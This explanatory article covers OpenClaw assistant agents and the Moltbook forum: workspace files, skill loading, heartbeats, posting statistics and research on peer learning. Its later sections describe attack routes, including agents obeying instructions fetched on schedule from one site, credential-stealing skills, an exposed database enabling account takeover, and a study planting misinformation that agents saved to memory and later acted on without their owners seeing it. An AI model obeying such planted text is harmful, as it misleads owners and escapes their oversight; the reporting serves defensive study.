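# Self-improvement and skill-sharing communities among assistant agents

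## What are these communities, and how does an assistant agent take part in one?

An assistant agent is an AI system that carries out tasks for one person or organisation, its owner, using tools and files that persist between sessions. It might sort the owner's email, compare car prices or write and run code. Since late January 2026, many such agents have posted on internet forums for agents, where they describe how they did tasks, share instructions and scripts, and comment on each other's posts. The best known is Moltbook, which opened on 28 January 2026 and has belonged to Meta since March. Most of the agents on it run on OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install on their own computer.

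The agents on such a site are peers. They usually have different owners, and none has authority over another. Their exchanges differ from ordinary chatbot output because an agent can save what it reads. If a peer's post leads an agent to install new instructions or write itself a note, the post may still affect the agent after the visit ends.

### OpenClaw and its files

OpenClaw runs on the owner's machine and uses an outside language model, such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models. It sends text to the model and carries out the commands that come back. The owner talks to it through a messaging app such as Telegram or Signal. The model works only from its context, the text available to it while it produces an answer. That text is gone when the session ends, so anything meant to last has to be saved in a file.

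These files sit in a folder that OpenClaw calls the workspace. A page of the official documentation, OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, gives the standard set, of which these matter most here:

| File | Contents | When it enters the context |
|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries | Every session |
| AGENTS.md | Operating instructions, including how to use memory | Every session |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences and current projects | Every session, up to 4,000 characters |
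| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts, decisions and short summaries | The private main session only |
| Daily memory logs | Notes, one file per day | Today's and yesterday's, as a recommended habit |
| skills folder | Instructions for kinds of task | A short listing at first, the full text on demand |

All of this is plain text, which the owner can open and correct. OpenClaw's default instructions also allow the agent to review and update MEMORY.md without asking. By default, OpenClaw cuts off a long startup file at 20,000 characters and the whole set at 60,000, so an agent that keeps adding to its memory file will eventually stop seeing part of it. Unless the owner turns on sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed-off area, the agent's tools can also reach files on the machine outside this folder.

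Agents on the forums compare these arrangements at length. After a month of daily observation in early 2026, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other*, reported that many agents had converged on the same memory system: a curated long-term file, daily logs, notes on tools and separate skill files. They acknowledge that shared defaults may explain part of this. The defaults probably explain most of it, since the system is nearly identical to the one OpenClaw sets up on installation. Posts that proposed something different are better evidence of agents working on their own memory. In one, an agent claimed that its vector search had cut its token use by 95%.

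### How a skill loads

A skill file, normally named SKILL.md, contains written instructions for a kind of task and may come with scripts and reference documents in the same folder. It begins with a name and a one-line description. *SkillNet* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a project that has gathered more than 600,000 skills into one repository, divides the use of a skill into discovery, activation and execution. During discovery, the agent sees only names and descriptions. When a task matches a description, the agent activates the skill by reading its full instructions, then executes it by following them and running any code included.

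Skills are loaded in stages because a model that had to read every skill in full before each answer would be slow and expensive. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, another documentation page, each listed skill adds about 97 characters to the prompt on top of its name, description and file location. If those three fields take 200 characters per skill, fifty skills come to about 15,000 characters. Language models process text in tokens, fragments of about four characters each, so this is some 3,700 tokens, a manageable amount compared with the full text of fifty long manuals. If the listing exceeds its size limit, OpenClaw shortens the descriptions or drops them, and the agent can search its installed skills by keyword.

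The model uses a skill's one-line description to decide whether to open the rest. An owner who glances at the listing has seen almost none of the instructions the skill contains for the agent.

A newly installed skill goes by default into the workspace folder, which takes precedence over every other location, so it overrides a built-in skill of the same name. An agent can also write skills from experience, through a feature called Skill Workshop. These stay private to that agent unless somebody publishes them.

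### Joining Moltbook and coming back

Moltbook uses the skill system to recruit its members. Two days after the site opened, the software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, set out how an agent joined:

1. The owner sends the agent a link to Moltbook's skill file and tells it to follow the instructions there.
2. The agent downloads that file and three companions, including one for the heartbeat and one for messaging, into its own skills folder.
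3. It registers an account through Moltbook's API, the interface by which programs send commands to a site, and passes a claim link to its owner.
4. The owner posts on X to prove ownership, which ties the account to a person.
5. The agent adds a Moltbook entry to its list of periodic tasks.

The last step keeps an account active through a heartbeat, a scheduled prompt that makes an agent act without a new request from its owner. In the version that most early Moltbook agents used, OpenClaw sent this prompt every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for some Anthropic accounts, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*. The agent then worked through a checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. Under Moltbook's entry in that checklist, if four hours or more had passed since the last visit, the agent would fetch a page of instructions from moltbook.com, follow it, and note the time in memory. Willison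 immediately pointed out that because every member agent was fetching and obeying instructions from one website on a schedule, whoever controlled the site, or broke into it, could instruct them all.

These heartbeats ran in the agent's main session, which loads MEMORY.md, so by default an agent had its owner's private notes in context while it read strangers' posts.

Both OpenClaw and Moltbook have since changed this arrangement. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how scheduled checks became ordinary automation jobs, each with its own prompt, timetable and notes, which the owner can list, edit or delete. A new installation gets one such job, which still runs every 30 minutes in the main conversation. The program no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs, so following the January instructions literally would now have no effect. *Quem decide o que a IA publica?* (2026), an investigation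 by the Brazilian business magazine Exame, found that claiming a Moltbook account in October 2026 required a confirmed email address as well as the post on X. By then, the site's documentation advised a visit every half-hour to check notifications, answer comments, read the feed and vote.

Owners differ in how closely they script their agents' visits. In the experiment behind *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), the researchers gave all their agents a seven-step HEARTBEAT.md that required every step on every visit, beginning with replies to comments on the agent's own posts. The agents wrote these replies themselves, but they replied because the file required it. The researchers scheduled a visit every 20 minutes and collected about 400 sessions per agent in a week.

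### Forums, marketplaces and knowledge exchanges

Moltbook is laid out like Reddit, with threads, votes and topic communities called submolts. One January post in the submolt m/todayilearned described how an agent had gained remote control of its owner's Android phone, and linked to a setup guide that Willison judged really useful. Chen and colleagues describe The Colony as a forum for long, reflective posts of notably higher quality than Moltbook's, and 4claw as an anonymous board with frank technical argument. More than 130 platforms for agents appeared within weeks of Moltbook's launch, and at least 40% of them soon stopped working. One agent that had registered on over 130 of them suggested judging the remaining platforms by whether anyone there had ever changed their mind.

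A skill marketplace is for sharing installable files rather than for conversation. ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, already offered thousands of skills in January 2026. A single command downloads a skill into the agent's workspace. In response to malicious skills found there early on, ClawHub now shows security scan results on each skill's page. An agent's owner can also set a policy that blocks an installation before it completes.

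Knowledge exchanges, such as cq and Context Hub, are databases where agents store and look up short, checked lessons. An agent queries an exchange during a task to solve a particular problem, whereas on a forum it reads whatever appears in the feed.

The three overlap in use. A forum post may link to a skill on ClawHub, and an agent may copy a useful paragraph from a thread into its memory file. They leave very different evidence, though. A forum records who wrote what and who answered, but not whether any reader installed or used what was discussed.

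### From November 2025 to October 2026

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, first released OpenClaw on 24 November 2025 under the name Warelay. By January 2026 it was called Clawdbot. He renamed it Moltbot on 27 January, after trademark complaints from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and OpenClaw three days later. The forum, Moltbook, took its name from Moltbot. Its founder, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht, said he had written none of the forum's code and had directed an AI assistant to build it.

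Growth was very fast, at least by the reported counts. On 30 January the front page showed 32,912 agents and 3,130 posts. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper from largely the same group, reports 2.45 million registered agents at the time of its analysis, which covered posts from the site's first twelve days. On 14 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over OpenClaw. Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed price and brought the team into its Superintelligence Labs division.

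Both projects are still running. The OpenClaw Foundation released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026, which installs faster and lets several people share a session. On 1 October, Moltbook reported 2.92 million registered agents, not many more than in its first weeks. Only 214,000 of them (7.3%) were listed as verified and linked to a person. Exame collected 24,538 posts through the public API and found that the site had become narrower and more technical since it went viral. Posts about agent engineering rose from 15.7% of the early sample to 27.6% of the sample from June to September, while the share of posts from the ten busiest accounts rose from 6% to 52%. The site listed more than 33,000 submolts, but 80% of the recent posts were in one, "general".

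Most of the research on Moltbook uses data from January and February, when the forum had many more participants than it does now and somewhat less discussion of work.

### How far the posts are the agents' own

When a post appears under an agent's name, the agent's owner may have written it word for word, told the agent to post on some subject, or only set up a persona and a schedule months earlier and not checked since. The post looks the same to forum readers in each case.

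Nobody can be certain who wrote a given post from Moltbook's first days. The site could not tell whether a poster was a program, and Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, joined and posted by hand by copying the commands that agents use. On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an unsecured database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Moltbook went offline to fix the flaw and reset every agent's access key.

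In February the site introduced a reverse CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep humans out. Before a post appears, the poster may have to solve an arithmetic puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text, within a time limit that is long enough for a language model but too short for most people. A person can easily get around this by writing a script that hands the puzzle to a model. Even when an agent solves the puzzle itself, the result shows only that software was involved in submitting the post, so an owner who dictates every word through an agent will pass every time.

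Chen and colleagues give the most direct estimate of human involvement. They studied 4,217 posting agents, after removing spam, from 28 January to 9 February, and estimated that humans steered 15 to 20% of active posters to some degree, or about 630 to 840 accounts. They classified the majority as fully autonomous. The estimate is weakly supported because it relies on posting patterns, which are hard to interpret, and on profile disclosures, which miss owners who steer their agents without saying so.

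*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) made the most systematic attempt to use post timing to distinguish autonomous posting from human prompting. Its premise is that an agent on a heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person prompts it at irregular ones. The test divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by their mean to get the coefficient of variation. A value below 0.5 counts as a sign of autonomous posting and one above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting. Most accounts leaned towards irregular posting, which at face value suggests much more human steering than Chen's group estimated. The paper also found that timing was unrelated to promotional language and other signs of human influence in the text, which would be expected if some owners set up an advertising bot and let it run on schedule.

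Regular timing is good evidence of automation, but irregular timing is weaker evidence of human prompting. *Autoreflection* (2026) argues that an agent may act off-schedule because another agent mentioned it, because the site limited its requests and it tried again later, or because its owner shut the laptop, and that it may also check the forum without posting. Bursts of activity can also make an automated agent's timing look irregular. If an agent wakes exactly every four hours and acts five times within a few seconds, four of every five gaps are close to zero and the fifth is close to four hours. The mean gap is then 48 minutes, the standard deviation 96 minutes and the coefficient of variation 2.0, which is well within the range for human prompting even though no human was involved.

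*Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of its data and classed 99 of them as irregular, with coefficients well above 0.7. Yet their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and for many it was under one. The most active had performed 58,995 actions at a median interval of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which used another dataset, recorded one account that made 6,384 posts in 15 days, about 425 a day. Even with a visit every half-hour, that would be nearly nine posts a visit, so the account was probably built for posting rather than a personal assistant that visited between other tasks. That paper did not check that all the accounts in its data were non-human, and it restricts its conclusions to the text itself.

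Software probably produced most of the content on Moltbook. We don't know how much of it the owners had asked for, and the 15 to 20% figure is best treated as a rough guess about one two-week period. This uncertainty matters a great deal for claims about what agents choose to discuss when left alone. It hardly matters for some other purposes, such as finding useful scripts, because a script that fixes a broken calendar sync is just as useful if a person told the agent to share it.

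It also matters for any count of participants. In February, the security firm Wiz found another exposed database, which listed 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 accounts each. Many of those accounts may never have posted. But if one person runs dozens of active accounts, a skill that spreads among them has not passed between peers, and counting accounts would still make it look popular.

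## What do agents share, and do other agents respond?

In Moltbook's first days, an agent that works for a family physician published a post titled "Built an email-to-podcast skill today". The physician gets a medical newsletter by email every day and wanted to hear it on his commute, so he and the agent had built a skill that turns it into a podcast. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that other agents suggested improvements to how the skill splits up the text and adapts the podcast to its listener, and that the post had 2,413 upvotes and 76,384 comments by mid-February.

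Other posts dealt with the agents' own limitations. *Best Of Moltbook*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the site's first days, describes a post in which an agent complained in Chinese about context compression, the shortening of its record of earlier work to stay within its context limit. The agent called it embarrassing to keep forgetting things and said it had registered a second Moltbook account after forgetting the first. It shared its tips for coping and asked whether anyone had found something better. The replies were split evenly between Chinese and English, apart from one in Indonesian. The post was the second-most-upvoted on the site at the time, behind an account of a routine coding task that commenters called "brilliant" and "fantastic".

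Between 10 and 16 February another agent posted "150 runs later: What a recursive self-improvement loop actually looks like". A scheduler started the agent every 15 minutes, a pace at which 150 runs take about a day and a half. On each run it took the next open task from a written plan, did it, ticked it off and logged it. When every task was done, it wrote another plan. Nothing in this description changes the underlying model, whereas "recursive self-improvement" usually means that an AI system builds a more capable successor. The agent was sharing a work routine that any other agent with a scheduler and a text file could copy. Chen and colleagues counted 26 comments on the post.

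Much of the practical advice was about working for an owner. Agents that discussed when to wake their owners agreed to do so at once for anything involving money, safety or an irreversible step, and otherwise to wait until morning. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (Ayan, 2026) reproduces a post that recommended doing only dull, reversible jobs at night, such as rebuilding indexes and drafting posts, and never deleting anything. By September 2026 the most-upvoted titles had become more specialised. Exame found that they covered tool calls that stay in a queue after losing their authorisation, and approvals that ought to expire.

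Most of the early agents ran on the same model, so it isn't obvious why one would know a trick that another didn't. Astral Codex Ten suggested that agents might discover things during their own projects. The podcast skill fits this explanation, since it began with one physician's request. The blog left open whether such discoveries happen often enough to make other agents more productive, and whether the tips were real. An owner may also have prompted any particular post.

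Posts like these made up a small part of the site. Ayan collected 2.19 million posts up to 29 March and found that 62.8% were token operations, mostly short lines of code that accounts post to claim cryptocurrency tokens. A program outside Moltbook reads these posts and credits the tokens. The accounts that posted them had an overlap of under 4% with those that wrote ordinary text. Of the 815,779 conversational posts, about 29% were about AI, agents and their tools, 11% cryptocurrency and finance, 9% Moltbook itself, and 7% consciousness, identity and memory. Much of the rest was miscellaneous, including posts on food, religion and sport.

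### How-to posts and questions

Chen's group wrote two papers in February 2026 that treat Moltbook as a learning community. For the first, the group collected 68,228 posts from the twelve days to 9 February and discarded 58% as token spam, leaving 28,683. The second covers 231,080 posts and 1.55 million comments from the three weeks to 16 February. Because the periods overlap and the papers share a lead author and most of their team, agreement between them isn't independent confirmation. The group also ran its own agents and took part in these communities, as it disclosed in a separate month-long observational study of agent platforms. This gave the researchers useful knowledge of how owners set up their agents, but also some stake in finding the communities interesting.

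Both papers sorted posts by keyword. In the twelve-day study, a post counted as a how-to if its title contained a word such as "skill", "tutorial" or "setup". How-to posts were only 6% of the sample, but they averaged 181 comments, compared with 44 for conceptual posts and 51 for everything else. They also received about twice as many upvotes as the rest.

These averages depend heavily on a few very large threads. The 1,755 how-to posts drew about 318,000 comments, roughly 74,000 of them on the podcast post. Without that post, the average falls to about 139 comments per post, still well above the other categories. Comments on security posts were even more concentrated in the first phase of the three-week study, when a warning about a credential-stealing skill drew about half of them.

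The three-week study found a smaller advantage for how-to posts. In its first phase, they averaged 47.5 comments, compared with 31.7 for all posts. By the last phase, they averaged 2.2, slightly fewer than the 2.4 for posts about consciousness and identity. However, the two studies defined how-to posts differently. The later study's keywords included the word "how" on its own, and it classified 15 to 18% of posts as how-to. Over a quarter of those also matched its keywords for conceptual posts, and more than 40% of all posts matched no category.

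The researchers checked their keyword rules against posts they had coded by hand. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa was 0.72 in the earlier study and 0.71 in the later one. That is high enough to show that how-to posts attracted attention in the first two weeks, but not to measure how much.

The agents posted far more statements than questions. The twelve-day study counted 11.4 posts without a question for every post with one. In the three-week study, the ratio was 8.9 to 1 in the first phase, 9.4 to 1 in the second and 9.7 to 1 in the third. The twelve-day study looked for a question mark in the title or first sentence, while the three-week study checked only the title. In a hand-coded sample, 94% of the posts that the three-week study flagged were questions, and it caught 87% of all the questions.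 Correcting for these errors lowers the first-phase ratio only to about 8 to 1, so they don't explain why questions look rare.

Chen and colleagues compared the 11.4 to 1 ratio with human forums, where they say there are usually two to five questions for every statement. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because people go to learning forums and sites such as Stack Overflow to ask for help, while Moltbook is a general discussion site. The share of questions also varied widely by subject: 31% of posts in the philosophy submolt were questions, compared with 4% in introductions. The researchers suggest that training rewards language models for confident, informative answers. This is plausible, but neither study tested it.

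Agents that asked questions got about as much response as those that made statements. In the three-week study, questions drew more comments on average than statements in every phase (41.1 against 30.7 in the first), but in the twelve-day study they drew fewer (48.4 against 59.8). These averages are unstable, so the difference could easily come from a few threads.

### What agents write in reply

The twelve-day study examined 138 comments from five threads to see what commenters were doing. Two researchers coded every comment independently and agreed well, with a kappa of 0.78.

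| Type of comment | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 22% | "This analogy is gold" |
| Spam | 19% | Link promotion, generic praise |
| Extension of the idea | 18% | "Same model applies to autonomous systems" |
| Application | 12% | "Saving this to my local learnings" |
| Other languages | 9% | Chinese, Portuguese, German |
| Question | 8% | "What's your architecture?" |
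| Reflection on thinking or memory | 7% | "Persistence has layers: state, knowledge" |
| Enforcing norms | 5% | Telling off a spammer |

Agents sometimes extended each other's ideas in specific ways. One agent explained smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, as databases with permissions. Another replied that it used the same idea for outside services, treating each as a database with a login.

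Only about 17 comments were about applying a lesson, the kind that matters most for peer learning. The researchers had the comments but not the agents' files, so they couldn't check whether an agent that said it was saving a tip had done so. They also took only the first 25 to 30 comments from each of the five threads, two of which were how-to posts with over 1,000 comments. The percentages therefore describe early comments on a few popular threads and could be quite different for Moltbook as a whole.

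Agents rarely answered each other's comments. In the three-week study, 93% of comments responded to the original post and only 7% responded to another comment, compared with 30 to 50% on Reddit. Chen's group calls this pattern "parallel monologue". The comments were long, averaging 289 characters in the first phase and 518 in the last.

Moltbook's API returned at most 100 comments per post, oldest first. Early comments are more likely to answer the post itself, so the sample may overstate how rarely agents reply to each other's comments in busy threads. Two results suggest that the effect is small. In the last phase, when most posts had fewer than 100 comments and the sample was nearly complete, the share of replies to other comments was still only 8.2%. *Form Without Function* also re-collected 7,243 of the busiest threads at full depth and found that in 85.6% of conversations, no reply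 received a reply. It reports that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads.

Other groups found similar results. Ayan reported that 93.4% of comments reply to the post, and *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* (2026) reported about 94%, based on 10.7 million comments from the first three weeks. This is the best-supported finding about how agents behave on Moltbook.

The comments relate to the posts. Ayan used a language model to convert posts and comments into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured how close each comment was to its post. Real pairs scored 0.182 on average and random pairs 0.117. The difference is modest, but far too consistent across 50,000 pairs to be chance. *Form Without Function* tested whether a comment supports or disputes what the post argues, and found that it did neither in 64.6% of cases. Agents therefore usually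 respond to the subject of a post but seldom discuss its argument.

Some of the largest threads contain very little discussion. Ayan found that 0.16% of posts had attracted 52.8% of all comments, mostly short, formulaic replies from a handful of bots. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) found only 45,507 accounts that had commented anywhere on Moltbook by the end of July. The podcast post has 76,384 comments, so some accounts must have commented on it repeatedly.

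Of the comments that Exame collected from popular posts, 651 contained what looked like leaked instructions or drafts from automated commenting, such as a note that the user wanted a short, genuine comment.

### How unequal participation is

Researchers usually describe inequality on Moltbook with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one has everything. If ten posts get 100 comments between them and each gets ten, the coefficient is 0. If one gets 91 and the others get one each, it is 0.81. The coefficient is the average difference in comments when every post is compared with every post, itself included, divided by twice the mean number of comments. In the second case the average difference is 16.2 and the mean is 10, which gives 16.2 / 20 = 0.81.

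For comments per post, the twelve-day study found an inequality coefficient of 0.91. The three-week study found 0.889 in its first phase, the value Moltbook would have if 11% of posts shared all the comments equally and the rest got none. The coefficient then fell to 0.707 and ended at 0.739. It fell as the huge threads disappeared, so the drop doesn't mean that agents had begun to spread their attention more fairly.

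Chen's group concludes that Moltbook is more unequal than human communities, citing coefficients of 0.5 to 0.7 for online course forums, 0.7 to 0.8 for Stack Overflow and 0.64 to 0.74 for six Reddit communities. But its Moltbook coefficients measure how much attention each post received, while research on participation in human forums usually measures how much each member wrote. Attention is very unequal among people too. *Attention Inequality in Social Media* (2016) found a coefficient of 0.59 for the number of tweets that Twitter users wrote, but the top 1% of users received far more attention than the other 99% combined.

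Community size also complicates the comparison. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) found that commenting on Reddit becomes more concentrated as a community grows, so a large site tends to look more unequal than a single subreddit, regardless of who its members are.

Studies that count what each account wrote allow a fairer comparison. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) compared Moltbook and Reddit communities on five matched topics and measured inequality at 0.84 on Moltbook and 0.47 on Reddit. The Moltbook value hardly varied by topic. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) measured 0.839 for all activity in the site's first days, so the inequality was there almost from the start.

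Most of this inequality comes from commenting. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) found a coefficient of 0.601 for posts written, close to the Twitter figure, but 0.926 for comments written and 0.992 for upvotes received. Chen's group suggests that the site's "hot" page makes attention more unequal by showing agents the posts that are already popular. Commenting is unequal because a few programs post comments constantly.

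### From 31.7 comments per post to 1.7

Chen and colleagues divided their three weeks into phases, based on changes in posting and a mass deletion of spam.

| | 27 January – 6 February | 7–9 February | 10–16 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts, without spam | 184,262 | 24,069 | 22,749 |
| Authors | 32,644 | 6,178 | 6,926 |
| Mean comments per post | 31.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| Median comments per post | 4 | 4 | 0 |

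The mean number of comments per post fell by 95% in under two weeks, in two steps. Between the first two phases, the mean fell because there were fewer very long threads, while the median post still got four comments. The median post stopped getting any response only after 10 February.

Little of the decline can be due to newer posts having had less time to collect comments before the researchers gathered the data on 16 February, because comments on Moltbook come quickly or not at all. Half of first comments arrived within 55 seconds according to *Form Without Function*, or within 18.5 minutes according to Ayan. These figures differ widely, but both are far shorter than a week. Old threads had also almost stopped growing. The podcast post had about 74,000 comments in the twelve-day study ending on 9 February, and 76,384 a week later.

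Token-minting spam flooded Moltbook on 9 February, and the site deleted 57,093 posts, including 89% of those Chen's group had recorded for that day. Comments kept falling after the spam had gone, so spam alone does not seem to explain the decline. The group takes the continued decline as a sign that the novelty had worn off and agents had returned to their main work. The group also suggests that agents may lack the social motives, such as a sense of belonging, that keep people in a community.

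*Form Without Function* explains shifts in the agents' activity by the instruction files they fetched from Moltbook and followed, rather than by their motives. The paper uses 41 archived snapshots to identify six changes to those files. Comments peaked at 2.2 million in one day between 4 and 6 February. On 11 and 12 February they fell below 10,000 a day, while posts rose to almost 149,000. After Moltbook redesigned its heartbeat file on 1 March, daily posts halved. The paper traces all three shifts to changes in the instructions. Limits that the site enforced had immediate effects, but general advice, such as to upvote good posts, had none until Moltbook made it a step in the agents' checklist.

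This explanation is more convincing than lost interest, because a change to the instruction file reaches every agent on a heartbeat within hours, and the drop was equally abrupt. But it is unproven, because no comparable group of agents kept the old instructions, and press coverage, spam and rate limits were all changing in the same two weeks.

For the last phase, the week of 10 to 16 February, Chen's group found 23,199 posts, far fewer than *Form Without Function* recorded for a single day of that week. Many of the missing posts were probably token operations that Moltbook had hidden or removed, but nobody has shown that they all were. The figure of 1.7 therefore covers only the posts that the API still returned on 16 February, which may not be typical of everything agents wrote that week.

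### Activity after February

Moltbook never returned to its early level of activity. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026), which followed the site until 14 April, found that it had settled at 12,000 to 35,000 posts a day and that activity did not visibly change when Meta bought it. The Decoder's *Meta acquires Moltbook, the Reddit-style platform built for AI agents* reported at the time that existing customers could keep using the site temporarily, and it was still open in October.

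Totals from three studies allow a rough estimate of how commenting changed. Chen and colleagues reported 775,620 posts and 12.1 million comments at the time of their twelve-day study. Ayan reported 2.36 million and 14.3 million by 29 March, and Di Ciocco and colleagues 3.25 million and 17.7 million by 31 July. Subtracting each total from the next gives these averages:

| Period | New posts per day | New comments per day | Comments per new post |
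|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January – 9 February | 65,000 | 1,010,000 | 15.6 |
| 9 February – 29 March | 33,000 | 45,000 | 1.4 |
| 29 March – 31 July | 7,000 | 28,000 | 3.9 |

Commenting fell by more than 95% after the launch period and then kept falling, though more slowly. Comments per post rose again in the spring, partly because token minting had faded. Only 8.2% of token posts ever got a comment, compared with 61.3% of conversational ones. The last row is the least certain because it subtracts Moltbook's own counts from a total that researchers collected themselves. If the researchers missed some posts or comments, the true daily figures are higher.

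Even 3.9 comments per post isn't low for a young forum. Di Ciocco's group compared Moltbook with Reddit in the first half of 2008, when Reddit had just begun to let users create communities. The group's data give averages of 2.9 comments per post for Reddit in that period and 5.5 for Moltbook in its first six months. The sites differed more in participation. On early Reddit, 41% of active users had written a comment, compared with only 25% of active accounts on Moltbook. Exchanges on Moltbook were also mostly one-way, while Reddit users more often replied to each other.

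Some comments on Moltbook add nothing. In Gautam and colleagues' archive, 18.5% of comments came from accounts that had posted exactly the same comment more than once, and 14.3% of posts came from accounts that had used exactly the same title more than once.

Few new agents joined after the spring. Ayan counted about 173,000 accounts that had posted by the end of March, and Di Ciocco's group counted about 180,000 by the end of July. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026), revised in October, reports over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. The forum has kept growing mainly because existing accounts keep posting.

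At least 40% of Moltbook's smaller rivals soon stopped working. Chen and colleagues found that their domains were for sale, their addresses led nowhere, or the sites were empty shells. ColonistOne, the agent that had registered on over 130 platforms, called the survivors "places" and the failures "forms", because on a form agents submit text and nobody responds meaningfully. This distinction comes from one agent's experience, and no one has tested it against a full list of platforms. It also doesn't fit Moltbook, which survived even though much of it is a form by this standard.

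A lack of demand may better explain the closures. Several of the platforms were marketplaces where agents could trade, freelance or sell skills to each other, and Chen's group put the marketplaces' total transaction volume at effectively zero. All the real value the group saw came from people's requests.

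## How can one agent's post change what another agent does?

An assistant agent can use what it reads on a forum while the text is still in its context, or save it for later. Only a saved lesson can lead to peer transfer, which is a lasting change in one agent's behaviour caused by something another agent shared.

### From post to action

In this invented example, an agent's owner misses a call because an emailed invitation gave the time in the sender's time zone. The agent posts a short how-to in m/todayilearned, advising others to check the time zone of every invitation before adding it to a calendar. Another owner's agent comes across the post during a heartbeat. The tip will help this second owner a week later only if four steps all succeed.

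| Step | In the example | How it can fail | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | The post enters the agent's context | The post is missing from the feed or arrives cut short | A log of the text that the site returned |
| Saving | The agent adds a line about time zones to MEMORY.md | It saves nothing, or a garbled version | A dated change to the file |
| Retrieval | The owner forwards an invitation while the line is in the context | The line is in a file that doesn't load | The full text sent to the model |
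| Action | The agent converts the time before adding the event | The model overlooks the line, or the tip doesn't suit this calendar | The calendar entry, compared with one made without the note |

An agent sees only the text that its tools return. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu et al., 2026) reports a limit of 4,000 characters, roughly 1,000 tokens, on each result, so a long how-to may arrive without its last steps. Early heartbeats ran in the same session as the owner's conversation, so a post the agent read could affect its work for the owner even if the agent saved nothing. The chat window hid the heartbeat's prompt and tool calls, and OpenClaw suppressed the agent's reply if nothing needed attention. An owner could therefore get an answer influenced by a stranger's post without knowing that the agent had visited the forum.

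Agents save lessons when their owners ask them to, or on their own initiative. OpenClaw can also prompt a save when a session grows too long. Before compressing the older parts into a summary, it may have a language model select what belongs in long-term memory. The saved note is usually shorter than the post, and shortening can change the meaning. "Check the time zone" might become "convert all invitations to Lisbon time", which is wrong for any invitation already in Lisbon time. The note may also omit its source, so the agent later presents a stranger's claim as its own knowledge and the owner has less reason to doubt it.

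A saved note has no effect until it is loaded into the context, so it matters where the agent saved it. A line in MEMORY.md loads in every private main session, unless the file exceeds its size limit. If the line is in a daily log instead, the agent stops reading it routinely after two days and must then search for it. If the agent put the time-zone tip in a skill described as "travel planning", it probably won't open that skill when the owner forwards an invitation to a video call.

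Even when the note is in the context, it may have little effect on what the model does. The advice can also cause mistakes in a different setup. If the second owner's calendar program already converts times, an agent that converts them again will put the call at the wrong hour.

None of these steps changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns input into output. OpenClaw sends text to a model and gets text back, so the lesson exists only in the agent's files. The agent loses the lesson if the owner deletes the line, but keeps it if the owner switches from Claude to DeepSeek, because the new model reads the same line. Posts could change the weights only if a company later trained a model on them, which would affect everyone who used that model, including owners whose agents had never visited a forum.

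### Evidence that the whole path works

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims that agents read in posts affect their later work for a user. They built a private replica of Moltbook and planted misinformation on it about software security, financial decisions and academic references. OpenClaw agents then read the posts during heartbeats.

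The posts, which contained no hidden commands, misled agents within the same session in up to 61% of cases. Through their ordinary saving habits, agents stored false claims in long-term memory in up to 91% of cases, and the claims influenced their behaviour in a later session in up to 76%. The appearance that other agents agreed with a claim swayed agents most in the short term.

These are the highest rates the researchers observed, so they don't show how often a typical post has an effect, and multiplying them together would be meaningless. The planted posts still had some influence in a more realistic test, which mixed them with harmless posts and let OpenClaw trim the context as usual. A useful tip could spread the same way, though agents may save good advice more or less often than they saved these claims. All the results come from the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026.

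Dube and colleagues are more sceptical that agents learn from each other. They analysed 361,605 posts and 2.8 million comments from 27 January to 18 February and inspected the software that assembles each agent's input. They conclude that apparent social learning may be "short-horizon contextual conditioning", in which an agent responds to the text in its current input and keeps no lasting memory of its social contacts.

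This is probably right for most posts, since an agent eventually loses whatever it doesn't write down. But it isn't always true, because an agent can save a forum tip to its memory file, as the agents in Zhang's experiment did with what they read. Dube's group had public text from 47,379 agents, while Zhang's group could follow a claim into an agent's memory, but only on a replica of Moltbook. Neither study shows how often agents on the real Moltbook saved what they read.

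### Three levels of learning

In their twelve-day study of Moltbook, Chen and colleagues separate three things that people might mean by saying that an agent learns.

*Discourse-level patterns* are exchanges that look like peer learning, such as one agent endorsing or extending another's idea. The posts and comments are enough to show that these exchanges occur.

*Operational adaptation* means that an agent changes its behaviour because of an interaction, for example by saving information to memory. To show this, a researcher needs the agent's files and logs. The researcher should be able to trace a change in a file to a particular post, and show that a later action differed from what the agent would otherwise have done.

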